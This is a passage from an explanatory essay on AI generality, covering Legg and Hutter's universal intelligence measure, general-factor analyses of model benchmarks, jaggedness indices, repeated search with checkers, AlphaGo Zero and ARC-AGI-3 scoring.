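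A person can notice a pattern in the order of coin flips, which Laplace's rule cannot. Suppose the flips so far are HTTHTTHTTHTT, with H for heads and T for tails. The rule uses only the totals, four heads and eight tails, and gives heads a probability of 5/14, or about 0.36, on the next flip. A person sees that HTT keeps repeating and is almost sure that heads comes next.

The fourth method, Solomonoff induction, considers every computer program that could have produced the flips so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones. With enough flips, it would learn any pattern that a short program can generate, such as the binary digits of pi, which look random to most people. No real computer can run the full method.

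| | Coin with 73% heads | Coin with 7% heads | HTT repeated | Binary digits of pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed guess of 0.73 | at once | never | never | never |
| Laplace's rule | after some flips | after some flips | never | never |
| A person | roughly | roughly | after some flips | rarely |
| Solomonoff induction | after some flips | after some flips | after some flips | after enough flips |

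Yudkowsky calls the ordering informal. A more general method can lose to a narrower one on problems that suit the narrower one. The fixed guess still beats Laplace's rule on the first few flips of the one coin it suits, and people tend to see patterns in random flips, a mistake that Laplace's rule cannot make. Yudkowsky answers that these losses are usually small, while a narrow method may never recover in a world it doesn't suit.

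### Why the theorem has so little force

In the game with three flips, every rule for guessing tied because all eight sequences counted equally. Suppose instead that three heads and three tails each come up 25 percent of the time, and the other six sequences equally share the remaining half. A player who always guesses that the third flip will match the second is then right two-thirds of the time, while one who always guesses the opposite is right one-third of the time. The theorem is still true, but it gives every sequence equal weight, and here the sequences are not equally likely.

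Someone who treated all longer sequences as equally likely would watch a coin land heads a thousand times in a row and still give tails an even chance on the next flip. Nobody reasons like this about real things, because the world has regularities. An electron, for example, has the same charge today as yesterday. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and wrote that Chollet's essay had "profoundly annoyed" him.

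Some regularities hold across very different environments. Yudkowsky points out that humans, unlike octopuses, have walked on the Moon. Evolution did not prepare humans for the Moon, but learning from past experience works there too.

Yudkowsky also answers the example of the human brain in an octopus's body. The part of the brain that controls movement may be like the fixed guess of 0.73, unable to learn anything else. Or it may be like Laplace's rule if it started as though it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. This version also begins at 73/100, but after a thousand typical flips of the coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time, its estimate is 143/1,100, or 0.13, and still falling. Two minds can therefore look equally specialised at first but differ greatly in what they can learn. Even if the part that controls movement were fixed, Yudkowsky thinks people could learn to steer an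 octopus-like robot from a control desk, as they have learned to fly aeroplanes.

Chollet also mentions children who grow up without human company and never acquire language. Yudkowsky replies that evolution does not prepare a brain for situations that almost never arise. Human vision needs light in childhood to develop properly, but that does not mean the ability to see is stored in the light.

The distinction between a starting point and a limit also weakens the argument that people must be specialised because evolution shaped them for survival. Evolution may have determined what people learn easily without fixing all that they can learn. But Yudkowsky's ordering does not show that people are very general either. The range between Laplace's rule and Solomonoff induction is huge, and the coin examples do not show precisely where people fall within it, or where AI models fall at all.

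By 2019, Chollet was calling human intelligence general "in a limited sense", which is close to what Yudkowsky had told him two years earlier. Goldfeder and colleagues quote the phrase and consider it a contradiction in terms.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already turned this kind of ordering into a single number. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they reviewed definitions from psychology and concluded that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be any game, puzzle or situation that responds to what an agent does and rewards it for doing well. Their formula is

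Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is one environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Chollet's formula uses the same notion of information. Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1. The sum, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

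Each additional bit of description halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter base this on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. If an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, even though a complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

Suppose, for example, that there were only three environments: two simple games with descriptions 5 and 6 bits long, and chess with a description of 20 bits. (A real description of chess would be much longer.) Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, earns the full reward at chess and nothing in the other two games, so it scores 1/2²⁰, or about 0.000001. A simple learning program earns 0.6 in each of the small games and nothing at chess, so it scores 0.6 × (1/32 + 1/64), or about 0.028. That is almost 30,000 times Deep Blue's score.

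Over the full range of environments, Legg and Hutter also rank Deep Blue below a program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards. Programs that remember more of the past or plan ahead rank higher. In one of their examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward each turn, or climb for no reward and collect a larger one on the way down. An agent that considers only the next turn stays at the bottom, except when it climbs by chance. AIXI ranks highest. It is a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, and no computer can run it. Legg and Hutter do not know where people would rank, but they suspect that people might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for the human senses.

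Nobody can calculate K in general, so nobody can calculate the measure exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the measure is not straightforward.

The choice of programming language is a more serious problem, because it determines which descriptions are short. In a language with chess built in, describing chess might take 3 bits instead of 20. If the descriptions of the small games stayed the same length, Deep Blue would score at least 1/8 and beat the learning program. Legg and Hutter expect simple languages to give similar rankings for very capable machines, but they admit that no elegant solution exists. This is Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection in mathematical form, since choosing a language also sets the weights.

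*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) agrees that intelligence is connected to making good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. If the real world is less simple than the measure assumes, an agent that expects simple explanations could score well and still make poor decisions.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition for another reason. They say no machine with finite resources could be very good in every environment a computer can simulate. This is true, but the measure does not require an agent to be good in every environment. An agent that fails in most of them still gets a score, and one agent can score higher than another.

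A simpler approach is to define generality as a system's average performance over whatever range of tasks the evaluator cares about, as Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) do in *On the Measure of a Model*. They do not assume that an inner quality called intelligence produces the scores. They add that an average can mislead, because two systems may have the same average even though one fails only at the hardest tasks and the other fails at some trivial ones. They would count the second system, which is jagged, as less general.

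Their formula divides 1 by the spread of a system's successes across levels of difficulty. Used alone, it would also penalise strength. A system that solved every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond would get a generality score almost three times that of a system that solved every task up to difficulty 10 and none beyond. A task's difficulty may also depend on who is solving it. For example, following a rope through a tangle is easy for a person but very hard for Fable 5.

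### Breadth and depth without perfection

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. In an article for the university, Erika Johnson reports that they define general intelligence as strong performance (depth) across several areas (breadth), such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. Their definition does not require perfection or mastery of everything, since no person has either. It also does not require a body that can move freely. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this did not make him less intelligent.

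The four look for increasingly demanding evidence, as they say people do when judging one another. The first level is ordinary conversation. The second includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and the third requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make. They judge that the leading models have reached the first two. They do not think false statements disqualify the models, because people have false memories too.

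Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, highlights a question others have raised about which human is meant when definitions require AI to do almost everything "a human" can do. If it is an imaginary person with every expert's skills, no actual person passes. Duraisamy largely accepts their conclusion but adds the word "jagged", because the models perform like experts at some tasks and fail at others.

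It is fair to hold machines to the standard that people meet, but the same test result can be weaker evidence when it comes from a machine. Someone who wins a mathematics medal can almost always count the patches of grassland in a photograph, so nobody checks. Fable 5 shows why an AI model has to be checked. Chen and colleagues could answer that blind people have general intelligence, so poor vision cannot rule it out. That is a good answer if the failures are limited to vision, but it would be less convincing if they extended to many unrelated areas, or if the models could not learn new tasks that people pick up quickly.

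*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the *Nature* piece, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from general intelligence to AGI. The change of term matters because many people expect more of AGI than of a generally intelligent person. OpenAI's definition, for example, requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, which no individual person does. *Turing cycles* objects more strongly to the question itself than to Chen and colleagues' argument.

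### Brains as Turing machines

LeCun had made his case against general intelligence on a podcast before the specialisation paper appeared. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that people's belief in their own generality is an illusion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines (idealised computers with unlimited memory that can carry out any program). He said they could therefore, in theory, learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

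This claim is too weak to show much about intelligence. With unlimited memory, a laptop could carry out any program too, but it does not learn law or physics by itself. Carrying out a program is also different from discovering which program to run. Goldfeder and colleagues make the related point that even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, people with limited time and memory can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

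Hassabis's other argument is better. LeCun had said that people are terrible at chess because they cannot remember enough possible moves. Hassabis answered that it is amazing people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. The specialisation paper provides another example when it remarks that writing a program that beats Carlsen is no longer particularly difficult. People write these programs, so although they may be poor at searching through chess moves, they are good at building machines that do it for them. Anyone who thinks people are limited to what evolution prepared them for has to explain how they manage this.

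### Words and predictions

Some of these disputes would disappear if everyone used the same definitions. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). The *Nature* piece came to nearly the opposite conclusion within weeks. But Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system that can do almost any cognitive task people can do, while Chen and colleagues compare the models with individual people. They might well agree on whether a particular model would pass a particular exam.

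LeCun and Hassabis likewise disagree about whether brains are general, although both said at Davos that current AI was far from human-level intelligence. LeCun called it delusional to expect AGI in a year or two and said that language models alone would not lead there. Later in 2026, The Decoder reported that Hassabis considered AGI possible within five years. Both forecasts could be right, especially if the first AGI is more than a language model.

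Other disagreements lead to different predictions. Researchers could train two systems with the same computing power, one only on proteins and the other on many subjects. If the resource argument is right, the specialist will do better on proteins. If the generalist regularly did better, even without developing separate parts for each subject, developers would have good reason to build general systems.

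Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages over AI as long as it works differently from the brain. According to the post about jobs, many of the agents' failings should shrink as tools improve. Both can be right for a while, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel would be wrong if better tools removed all of those advantages while the underlying models stayed as unlike the brain as they are now.

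Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini programme, illustrates both kinds of disagreement. According to The Decoder, he said that seven years ago he would probably have called today's models AGI, so his use of the word has changed. He also said they still can't learn from experience, which is a claim about the models. An employer could test this claim by giving a model the same job for three months and checking whether it made fewer mistakes by the end.

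## Whether the abilities of AI models rise together

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this pattern to a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across tests. If AI models have a general factor too, someone choosing a model can learn a good deal from one overall score, and the weighting of the separate tests matters less. Researchers who have looked for a general factor in AI models report figures that seem to conflict, but the figures often measure different things.

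### How to find a general factor

The calculation starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. Because tests use different scales, the researcher rescales each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. A model one standard deviation above the average then scores 1, whether it was ahead by 3 points or by 30. The researcher then calculates the correlation between every pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that the rescaled scores on the two tests are identical. A correlation of 0 means that high scores on one test are not associated with either high or low scores on the other.

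Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the usual formula for explaining these correlations. With a single factor, it is

score = loading × factor + error

Each model has its own value for the factor, and each test has a loading, which is how strongly its scores depend on the factor. Software looks for the values that best reproduce the correlations. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance (the square of the standard deviation) that the factor accounts for. That share is 81 percent for a loading of 0.9 and 25 percent for a loading of 0.5. Studies usually report the average of these percentages.

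The calculation does not show what the factor is. If a school tested children aged five to fifteen on reading, arithmetic and the long jump, it would find a strong general factor because older children are better at all three, not because reading and jumping draw on the same ability.

### A strong factor and a possible explanation

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in a study that Kearns summarises, analysed test results for 591 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public table on the Hugging Face website. The leaderboard listed 3,862 models in March 2024, but many were near-copies. The researchers found a general factor that strongly influenced every test, plus a second factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. The general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance, and the average correlation between two tests was 0.73. They had expected separate abilities like those psychologists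 describe in people, such as reasoning, knowledge of numbers, and reading and writing, but that arrangement did not fit the data.

Other early studies found similar patterns. Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that one dimension captured about 80 percent of the variance across 77 models and seven tests. Burnell and colleagues (2023) preferred three factors for their 29 models, but scores on their tests still had an average correlation of 0.56.

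Kearns thinks model size explains much of this. Larger models trained on more text do better at almost everything, so a sample that mixes small and large ones will produce a general factor, just as mixing ages does in the school. The largest model in Burnell and colleagues' sample had over a thousand times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest, and their most important factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of size. Kearns built an alternative in which size affects a model's abilities and those abilities affect its scores, with some error. It fitted leaderboard results better than the usual method by standard measures, and the dominant factor disappeared.

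This result weakens the inference from a general factor to a single inner ability, because an increase in size could improve many separate abilities at once. The scores still rise together, so a buyer who switches to a larger model can still expect it to be better at most things. But parameter count accounted for only 25 percent of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. Some of the rest may reflect the amount and quality of training data.

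All these models are also far weaker than those of late 2026. The samples were not random, and Kearns points out that companies may release only the models that do well in their own tests.

### Rising together and still jagged

A strong general factor can exist among models that are all very jagged. The scores in this table are invented:

| | Maths | Code | Everyday perception |
|---|---|---|---|
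| Model A | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Model B | 50 | 55 | 10 |
| Model C | 90 | 88 | 15 |
| Average person | 40 | 20 | 95 |

Among the three models, scores on every pair of tests correlate above 0.99, and a single factor accounts for more than 99 percent of the variance. Yet Model C is 50 points ahead of the average person in maths, 68 ahead in code and 80 behind in perception.

Dividing each column by its own standard deviation hides this. From Model A to Model C, maths rises by 70 points and perception by only 10, but after rescaling the two rises look almost the same. The calculation doesn't use the person's scores. The models even become more jagged as they improve. The gap between a model's best and worst results, measured against the person's, grows from 95 points for Model A to 148 for Model C.

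A model's scores can also be even when abilities don't rise together across models. Suppose three other models score (70, 72, 71), (72, 71, 70) and (71, 70, 72) on the same tests. Each pair of tests now has a correlation of −0.5, so a model that does better on one test can't be expected to do better on the others. But no model's scores differ by more than two points. If people scored about 70 on all three tests, none of these models would be jagged.

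Correlations across models show whether a model that does better than others at one task also does better at other tasks. Jaggedness depends on how one model's abilities compare with people's. The strength of the general factor in those correlations therefore cannot show whether AI models are jagged.

### Weaker factors in 2026

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReLE*, tested 304 models in Chinese on 22 kinds of ability, in areas that included law, medicine, finance, mathematics and the use of software tools. They report an "anisotropy index" of 0.74, which is 1 minus the average correlation between abilities. The average correlation was therefore 0.26, far below Ilić and Gignac's 0.73. (The two studies' headline numbers are nearly identical by coincidence, but one measures disagreement between tests and the other measures agreement.)

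Some of this independence comes from training for a particular format. Models specialised for work as agents averaged 69.1 overall, close to the commercial models' 69.4, but they scored 74.8 on tool use, while the commercial models scored 62.4. Fang and colleagues explain that developers had trained the specialised models on the test's exact format for calling tools, while other models lost marks for wordy answers or the wrong layout. A difference like this lowers the correlations but is weak evidence about intelligence.

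Fang and colleagues also changed how much each ability counted and found that a model's rank moved by an average of 11.4 places, compared with about 5 on older Chinese tests. They conclude that models are specialised rather than generally superior. But 11 places is less than 4 percent of a list of 304, so the overall order changed little. The change matters more when choosing among the best few models, since Gemini 3 Pro fell from first place to twelfth. The paper gives a total of 207,843 questions, but its own breakdown adds up to 175,971, so its figures need checking.

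*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two-player card games with betting and hidden cards. A program generated the rules, so the models were very unlikely to have seen the games before. Twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra, played more than 40,000 matches across 50 games. A single factor accounted for 38 percent of the variance. This is not comparable with the 65.6 percent figure, because Shadarevian and colleagues first subtracted each model's average strength, and with it most of what a general factor would normally capture. The 38 percent is a share of the remaining variance, which reflects where each model did better or worse than its own average. Stronger models gained most in games where the best move depended on how the rest of the hand would go.

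A separate calculation, closer to the original question, compares how much the models vary in overall strength with how much they vary in how well they suit particular games. The game-specific variation was 0.34 times as large as the variation in overall strength, so overall strength accounted for about three-quarters of the total. Without Llama 3.3 70B, by far the weakest player, the ratio rose to 0.65 and the share of overall strength fell to about 60 percent, although the margin of error was wide. One weak model can therefore make abilities look considerably more general.

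The models' ranking on the 50 games also predicted their ranking on six new ones, which included a board game, a market and a negotiation. The correlation between the original ranking and the combined results on the new games was 0.95. This is good evidence that the models have a general ability at two-player strategy. But the same software produced all the games, and none of them required looking at a picture or writing an essay.

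### One shape shared by six systems

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare their method to measuring a high jumper. Knowing that an athlete can clear two metres is more useful for predicting her next jump than knowing that she cleared 85 percent of past bars of unknown height. They wanted to measure each of an AI system's abilities in a similar way, by the difficulty of the tasks it can handle.

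They collected 19,535 questions from existing tests and had two AI models rate, from 0 to 5, how much each question demanded of various abilities. They combined abilities that tended to occur together, which left eight. They then estimated each system's level from which questions it got right, assuming that a system is more likely to succeed when its abilities exceed the question's demands.

The six systems, three from Google and three from OpenAI, had very similar profiles. Factual knowledge was the highest ability in five of them and averaged 5.59 on a logarithmic scale across all six. Planning averaged 1.99. The lowest was object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight, at 0.29. Scores varied much more between abilities than between systems.

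A pattern of scores that all models share doesn't affect correlations, because rescaling subtracts each test's average. This result is therefore compatible with Fang and colleagues' low correlations. It may not hold for the best models of late 2026, because the six systems included none of that autumn's flagships, and several were small, cheap versions.

The shape of the profiles is less certain than it looks from the scores. The systems correctly answered 59.0 percent of the questions involving factual knowledge and 45.8 percent of those involving object permanence, a far smaller gap than the one between the scores of 5.59 and 0.29. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that a demand of 4 on one ability is not necessarily equal to a demand of 4 on another. If the raters made knowledge questions seem harder than they were, all six systems would appear to know more than they did, and part of the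 shared shape would come from the ratings. Nobody gave the same questions to people, so the profiles do not show where the systems are above or below human level.

### Measuring a profile against people

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a measure that starts from human scores. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, convert each of a model's results into

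z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

A z of 2 means that the model is two human standard deviations above the average person, and a z of −1 means that it is one below. To keep extreme results from dominating, they suggest replacing anything above 3 with 3 and anything below −3 with −3. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of a model's z values:

J = √[ Σ (z − average z)² ÷ N ]

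where N is the number of tests. A model that is equally far above people at everything gets a J of 0, as does one that is equally far below them. People have uneven abilities too, but the index treats the human pattern as level and measures only how far a model departs from it.

Their example uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest with 15 questions, the model averaged 13.20 correct answers. People averaged 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so the model's z was 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's original grid puzzles, the model solved 41 percent. People solved 64.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so the model's z was −1.02. With only two tests, J is half the distance between the two z values, or 1.50.

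Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration of the method and do not endorse the two tests. The example also shows how much J depends on the choice of tests and people. Using nine maths tests with the same result and one visual test would reduce J from 1.50 to 0.90, even though the model is the same. The maths test compares the model with people they describe as experts, while the visual test compares it with people in general. Against ordinary adults, the model would probably be much further ahead in maths and J would be higher. The limit of 3 also means that a model's greatest strength could rise from three to thirty standard deviations above people without changing its score.

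Morris and colleagues discuss three ways to choose the tests. The first is to use a list of mental abilities, which can be as short as about ten to twenty headings, but users may not know what a low score on one means for their work. The second is to test practical skills such as writing or coding, which are easier to interpret, but one European list has about 14,000. The third is to test what people use AI for, which changes as the technology does.

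Fang and colleagues measure unevenness in a different sense. They adjust a model's scores on the 22 abilities for difficulty, then divide the spread of the adjusted scores by their average. They estimate each ability's difficulty from the results of ten leading models. If all ten were bad at something people find easy, the adjustment would treat it as difficult, and the weakness would largely disappear from the measure.

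Shadarevian and colleagues measure how much a model's results vary between similar games. They predict its strength on each game from its results on the other 49 and calculate the size of the errors, allowing for chance. Llama 3.3 70B was the most erratic at 0.35, while GPT-6 Astra scored 0.11, with a margin of error from 0 to 0.18. This measure may matter more to users than J, because a large weakness is easier to work around if it is predictable.

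### The strengths and weaknesses of GPT-6 Astra

The results for GPT-6 Astra show why such a profile is hard to draw. The first three rows come from the visual tests by Rasheed and colleagues, the fourth from OpenAI, and the last from Shadarevian and colleagues.

| | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Maths with figures | 92.5 | 78.7 |
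| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 98% | no comparable average |
| Decisions in betting games with a known solution | 99.1% without error | not tested |

The model trails people by 21.9 points in recognition and leads them by 13.8 in maths, but these gaps cannot be compared directly because the scores are on different scales. If people's scores had a standard deviation of 2 points in recognition and 15 in maths, the model would be about 11 standard deviations below people in recognition and less than one above them in maths. With other standard deviations, the maths result could be the more extreme.

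The last two rows have no human result for comparison. Most people could not begin to solve a research-level mathematics problem, so a human average near zero would mean little. The betting games have a mathematical solution, and the 99.1 percent measures how close the model came to perfect play, not how it compares with a good card player.

A low score can also reflect a wrong guess about an opponent more than a gap in ability. Astra had the highest average strength in the tournament, although its margin of error overlapped with those of the next three models. But in one simple game with three cards, its estimated strength was almost a chip below the average of the twelve models. Astra had worked out the mathematically correct strategy, which includes sometimes betting with the lowest card in the hope that the opponent folds. Its opponent, Llama, never folded in that position, so Astra lost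 six chips each time it bluffed. Each match was a single hand with no memory of earlier ones, so Astra could not learn how Llama played.

### Why training might produce jaggedness

One explanation for jaggedness is that developers train models most heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check. A computer can mark mathematics answers or run a program's tests millions of times, so developers can reward the model for every success. Morris and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may increase jaggedness, and that more varied data in the first stage of training may reduce it. They give no evidence for either suggestion, but offer both as possibilities for developers to investigate.

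Automatic checkers cannot be the whole explanation, because a computer could also produce and mark a million picture puzzles like the ones Claude Fable 5 failed. Either developers did not think such puzzles worth much training, or training on them did not help enough. Faults of taste, like those Mollick found in the course on Auden, fit the explanation better because no program can reliably detect them.

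Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, offer a mathematical version of the argument. Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps. For each step, one can estimate how much it should change each ability, and an ability's share is

share = size of its expected change ÷ total size of all the expected changes

If one training step is expected to raise maths by 6 units, code by 3 and perception by 1, their shares of the gain are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Shu and Wei prove that if the shares remain unequal throughout training, the total gains must be unequal too. The proof assumes that the steps do not harm these abilities and that each ability's growth stays roughly proportional to its share. Small errors from treating each step as a straight line can weaken the result.

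One proposed explanation for neglected abilities is that the training goal barely rewards them. Suppose almost all of the goal is to predict the next word, and a term with a weight of 0.02 rewards keeping a long plan consistent. If learning to predict the next word doesn't help with long plans, the ability to keep them consistent grows at about a fiftieth of the rate it would if its term had full weight.

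Like Goldfeder and colleagues, Shu and Wei argue that a fixed budget forces a trade-off between abilities. Their trade-off results partly from how they define shares, which always add up to 1. If a better training method doubled the gains in maths, code and perception from 6, 3 and 1 to 12, 6 and 2, every share would stay the same. Shu and Wei also allow for abilities that help or hinder one another.

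This part of the theory could explain how a general factor and jaggedness arise together. If maths and code strongly reinforced each other but helped perception only slightly, more training would improve all three, but perception would improve very little, as in the invented table. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how much these abilities help one another in a leading model.

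Shu and Wei make testable predictions. Shares early in training should predict later jaggedness better than model size does. Making a model larger without broadening its training goal should raise its scores but leave some jaggedness. Adding goals for neglected abilities should improve those abilities. Testing the first prediction requires measurements taken during training, so for most leading models only the companies that build them could do it. Shu and Wei acknowledge that the result also depends on which abilities are counted.

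Another explanation is that models look weak at perception because people are exceptionally good at it. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that perception requires far more computation than the reasoning people find difficult. Evolution prepared people for seeing and walking, but not for algebra. If this is the main reason models look weak at perception, rewarding visual tasks may help less than giving models more computation for seeing.

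### Whether the gaps are closing

Morris and colleagues repeated their calculation for a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro. The last row shows what a model with perfect scores on both tests would get.

| | Maths z | Visual reasoning z | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |
| Perfect scores | 2.50 | 1.57 | 2.04 | 0.47 |

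The model's visual reasoning score rose from 41 percent to 75 percent, moving from below the human average to above it, so the gap closed on this test at least. The fall in J is weaker evidence, because Gemini 2.5 Pro already had close to full marks in maths. It could gain only 0.5 there, but 2.6 in visual reasoning, so almost any large improvement would have made it look less jagged. Even a model with perfect marks on both tests would have a J of 0.47, because those marks would put it further above people on one test than on the other.

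ARC-AGI-1 had also been public for years, so developers had time to train models on similar puzzles. Fang and colleagues found that 41 percent of their models did well on standard tests, with an average score of 73.2, but badly on less familiar professional questions, with an average of 48.5. They also report that 18 percent of the models, some of them large, failed at basic tasks such as ordering the strokes of a Chinese character. A model may therefore improve on a famous test and still have a closely related weakness.

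The workplace profiles suggest that progress is uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 in planning, while the next best of the six systems scored 2.37. These scores can be compared directly because they measure the same ability. Object permanence, however, remained among Gemini's weakest abilities. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores within half a year also suggests that some large gaps can close quickly, at least with suitable software around the model.

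A more convincing test would give fresh questions about the same ability to an old model, a new model and a group of people, and allow both models the same tools. This would be easy for the picture puzzles, because a computer can generate new ones. It would be much harder for a literature course, where someone first has to notice that the readings are joyless.

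## What speed and repeated search can achieve

A fast system can try many answers in the time a person takes to think of one. This works as well as being clever at some tasks and achieves almost nothing at others, depending largely on whether there is a way to tell right answers from wrong ones and how much of the work is thinking.

### Sixty tries at one problem

Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem each time it tries, and each try is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in n tries is

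1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance of success on one try. With p at 0.05, the chance after 60 tries is about 95 percent.

| Chance per try | After 10 tries | After 60 tries | Tries needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% | 5 |
| 5% | 40% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.6% | about 30,000 |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | no number is enough |

These successes are useful only if there is a checker. Without one, the model has 60 answers, about three of them right, and choosing one at random still succeeds only 5 percent of the time. Choosing the most common answer works if the wrong answers are all different, but fails if the model makes the same mistake in many tries, such as subtracting the five small kiwis.

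An unreliable checker also limits what repeated search can achieve. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 tries right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also one in 20 wrong ones. It will accept the 50 right answers and about 48 wrong ones, so about 51 percent of accepted answers are right. At the same rates, making a million tries would not raise that percentage.

Some checkers are reliable but slow. In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky imagines showing somebody in 1517 the design of a modern air conditioner. Nobody then knew how the pressure and temperature of a gas are related, so that person could not have seen from the design that the machine would cool a house. Building it would have shown whether it worked, but a person who had to build every proposed design could not have tested many.

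The calculation also depends on the tries being independent. A model that solves 5 percent of a set of puzzles on its first try may have a 5 percent chance of solving each puzzle on every try, in which case 60 tries will solve nearly all of them. Or it may solve the same 5 percent every time and never solve the others, in which case more tries will not help. The first score is the same either way, so only repeating the test can distinguish the two possibilities.

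When there are too many possibilities, even a perfect checker and a very fast computer are not enough. Suppose a game has four possible moves each turn, and only one sequence of 50 moves wins. A computer that tried a billion sequences a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. A computer a thousand times faster could only handle sequences about five moves longer in the same time. Noticing that two of the four moves were always pointless would help far more than the extra speed, because the first computer could then finish in 13 days.

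### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, combined speed with a way of narrowing the search. It played Go, a board game with too many possible games for any computer to try them all. Before each move, the program explored some possible continuations, guided by a neural network that estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. After each game, the program trained the network to predict the winner and the moves the search had chosen. The improved network then made later searches better. The rules of Go determine the winner, so the program could always tell correctly who had won, and it could play as many games as its computers allowed.

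AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go and no human games. After three days and millions of games against itself, it played far better than any person. Yudkowsky considers this strong evidence about what machines can learn. He points out that even the most talented person, reinventing the game alone, could not be expected to beat a low-ranked professional. He describes AlphaGo Zero as more general than Laplace's rule but less general than the human mind. If a program could overtake all human knowledge of Go, he sees no strong reason why a later one could not overtake people at reasoning and science.

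Chollet had named Go programs in his essay as examples of extremely narrow AI. Under his later formula, needing millions of practice games greatly lowers a learner's score, even if the games take only three days. The trained program also couldn't use its skill outside Go. DeepMind later applied much the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, but it had to train a new network for each game.

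Part of this disagreement is about whether to judge the finished Go player or the method that produced it. The player was narrow, but the method worked for several games. Chollet separates a learner from the way of playing it learns, so the later successes count in favour of the learner. They do not show that it would work in science, because a laboratory has no complete rulebook that a program could use to simulate millions of experiments, and no rule for deciding which theory is correct.

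Whether AlphaGo Zero needed a lot of practice also depends on whether it is compared with one person or with humanity. One person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000, far fewer than the program did. But that person would also learn from teachers and books what other players had found out over many centuries. If 100,000 people each played 50 games a year, they would play five million games a year between them. AlphaGo Zero therefore learned much less from each game than a person does, but it may have needed fewer games than humanity did to reach a high standard from nothing.

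### A test that counts moves

Chollet and his colleagues at ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 so that a system could not succeed by trying everything. Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player gets no instructions on what these actions do or how to win, and the games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, so a player who passes the first level by luck will probably get stuck soon afterwards.

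ARC Prize keeps 110 of the 135 games private to make it harder for developers to prepare for them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize included only games that at least two of them finished. Some people can therefore solve each game, but a typical person may not be able to. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in that comparison, but it based the estimate on ARC Prize's records of play.

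For each level that a system completes, the score is

(moves a person needed ÷ moves the system needed)²

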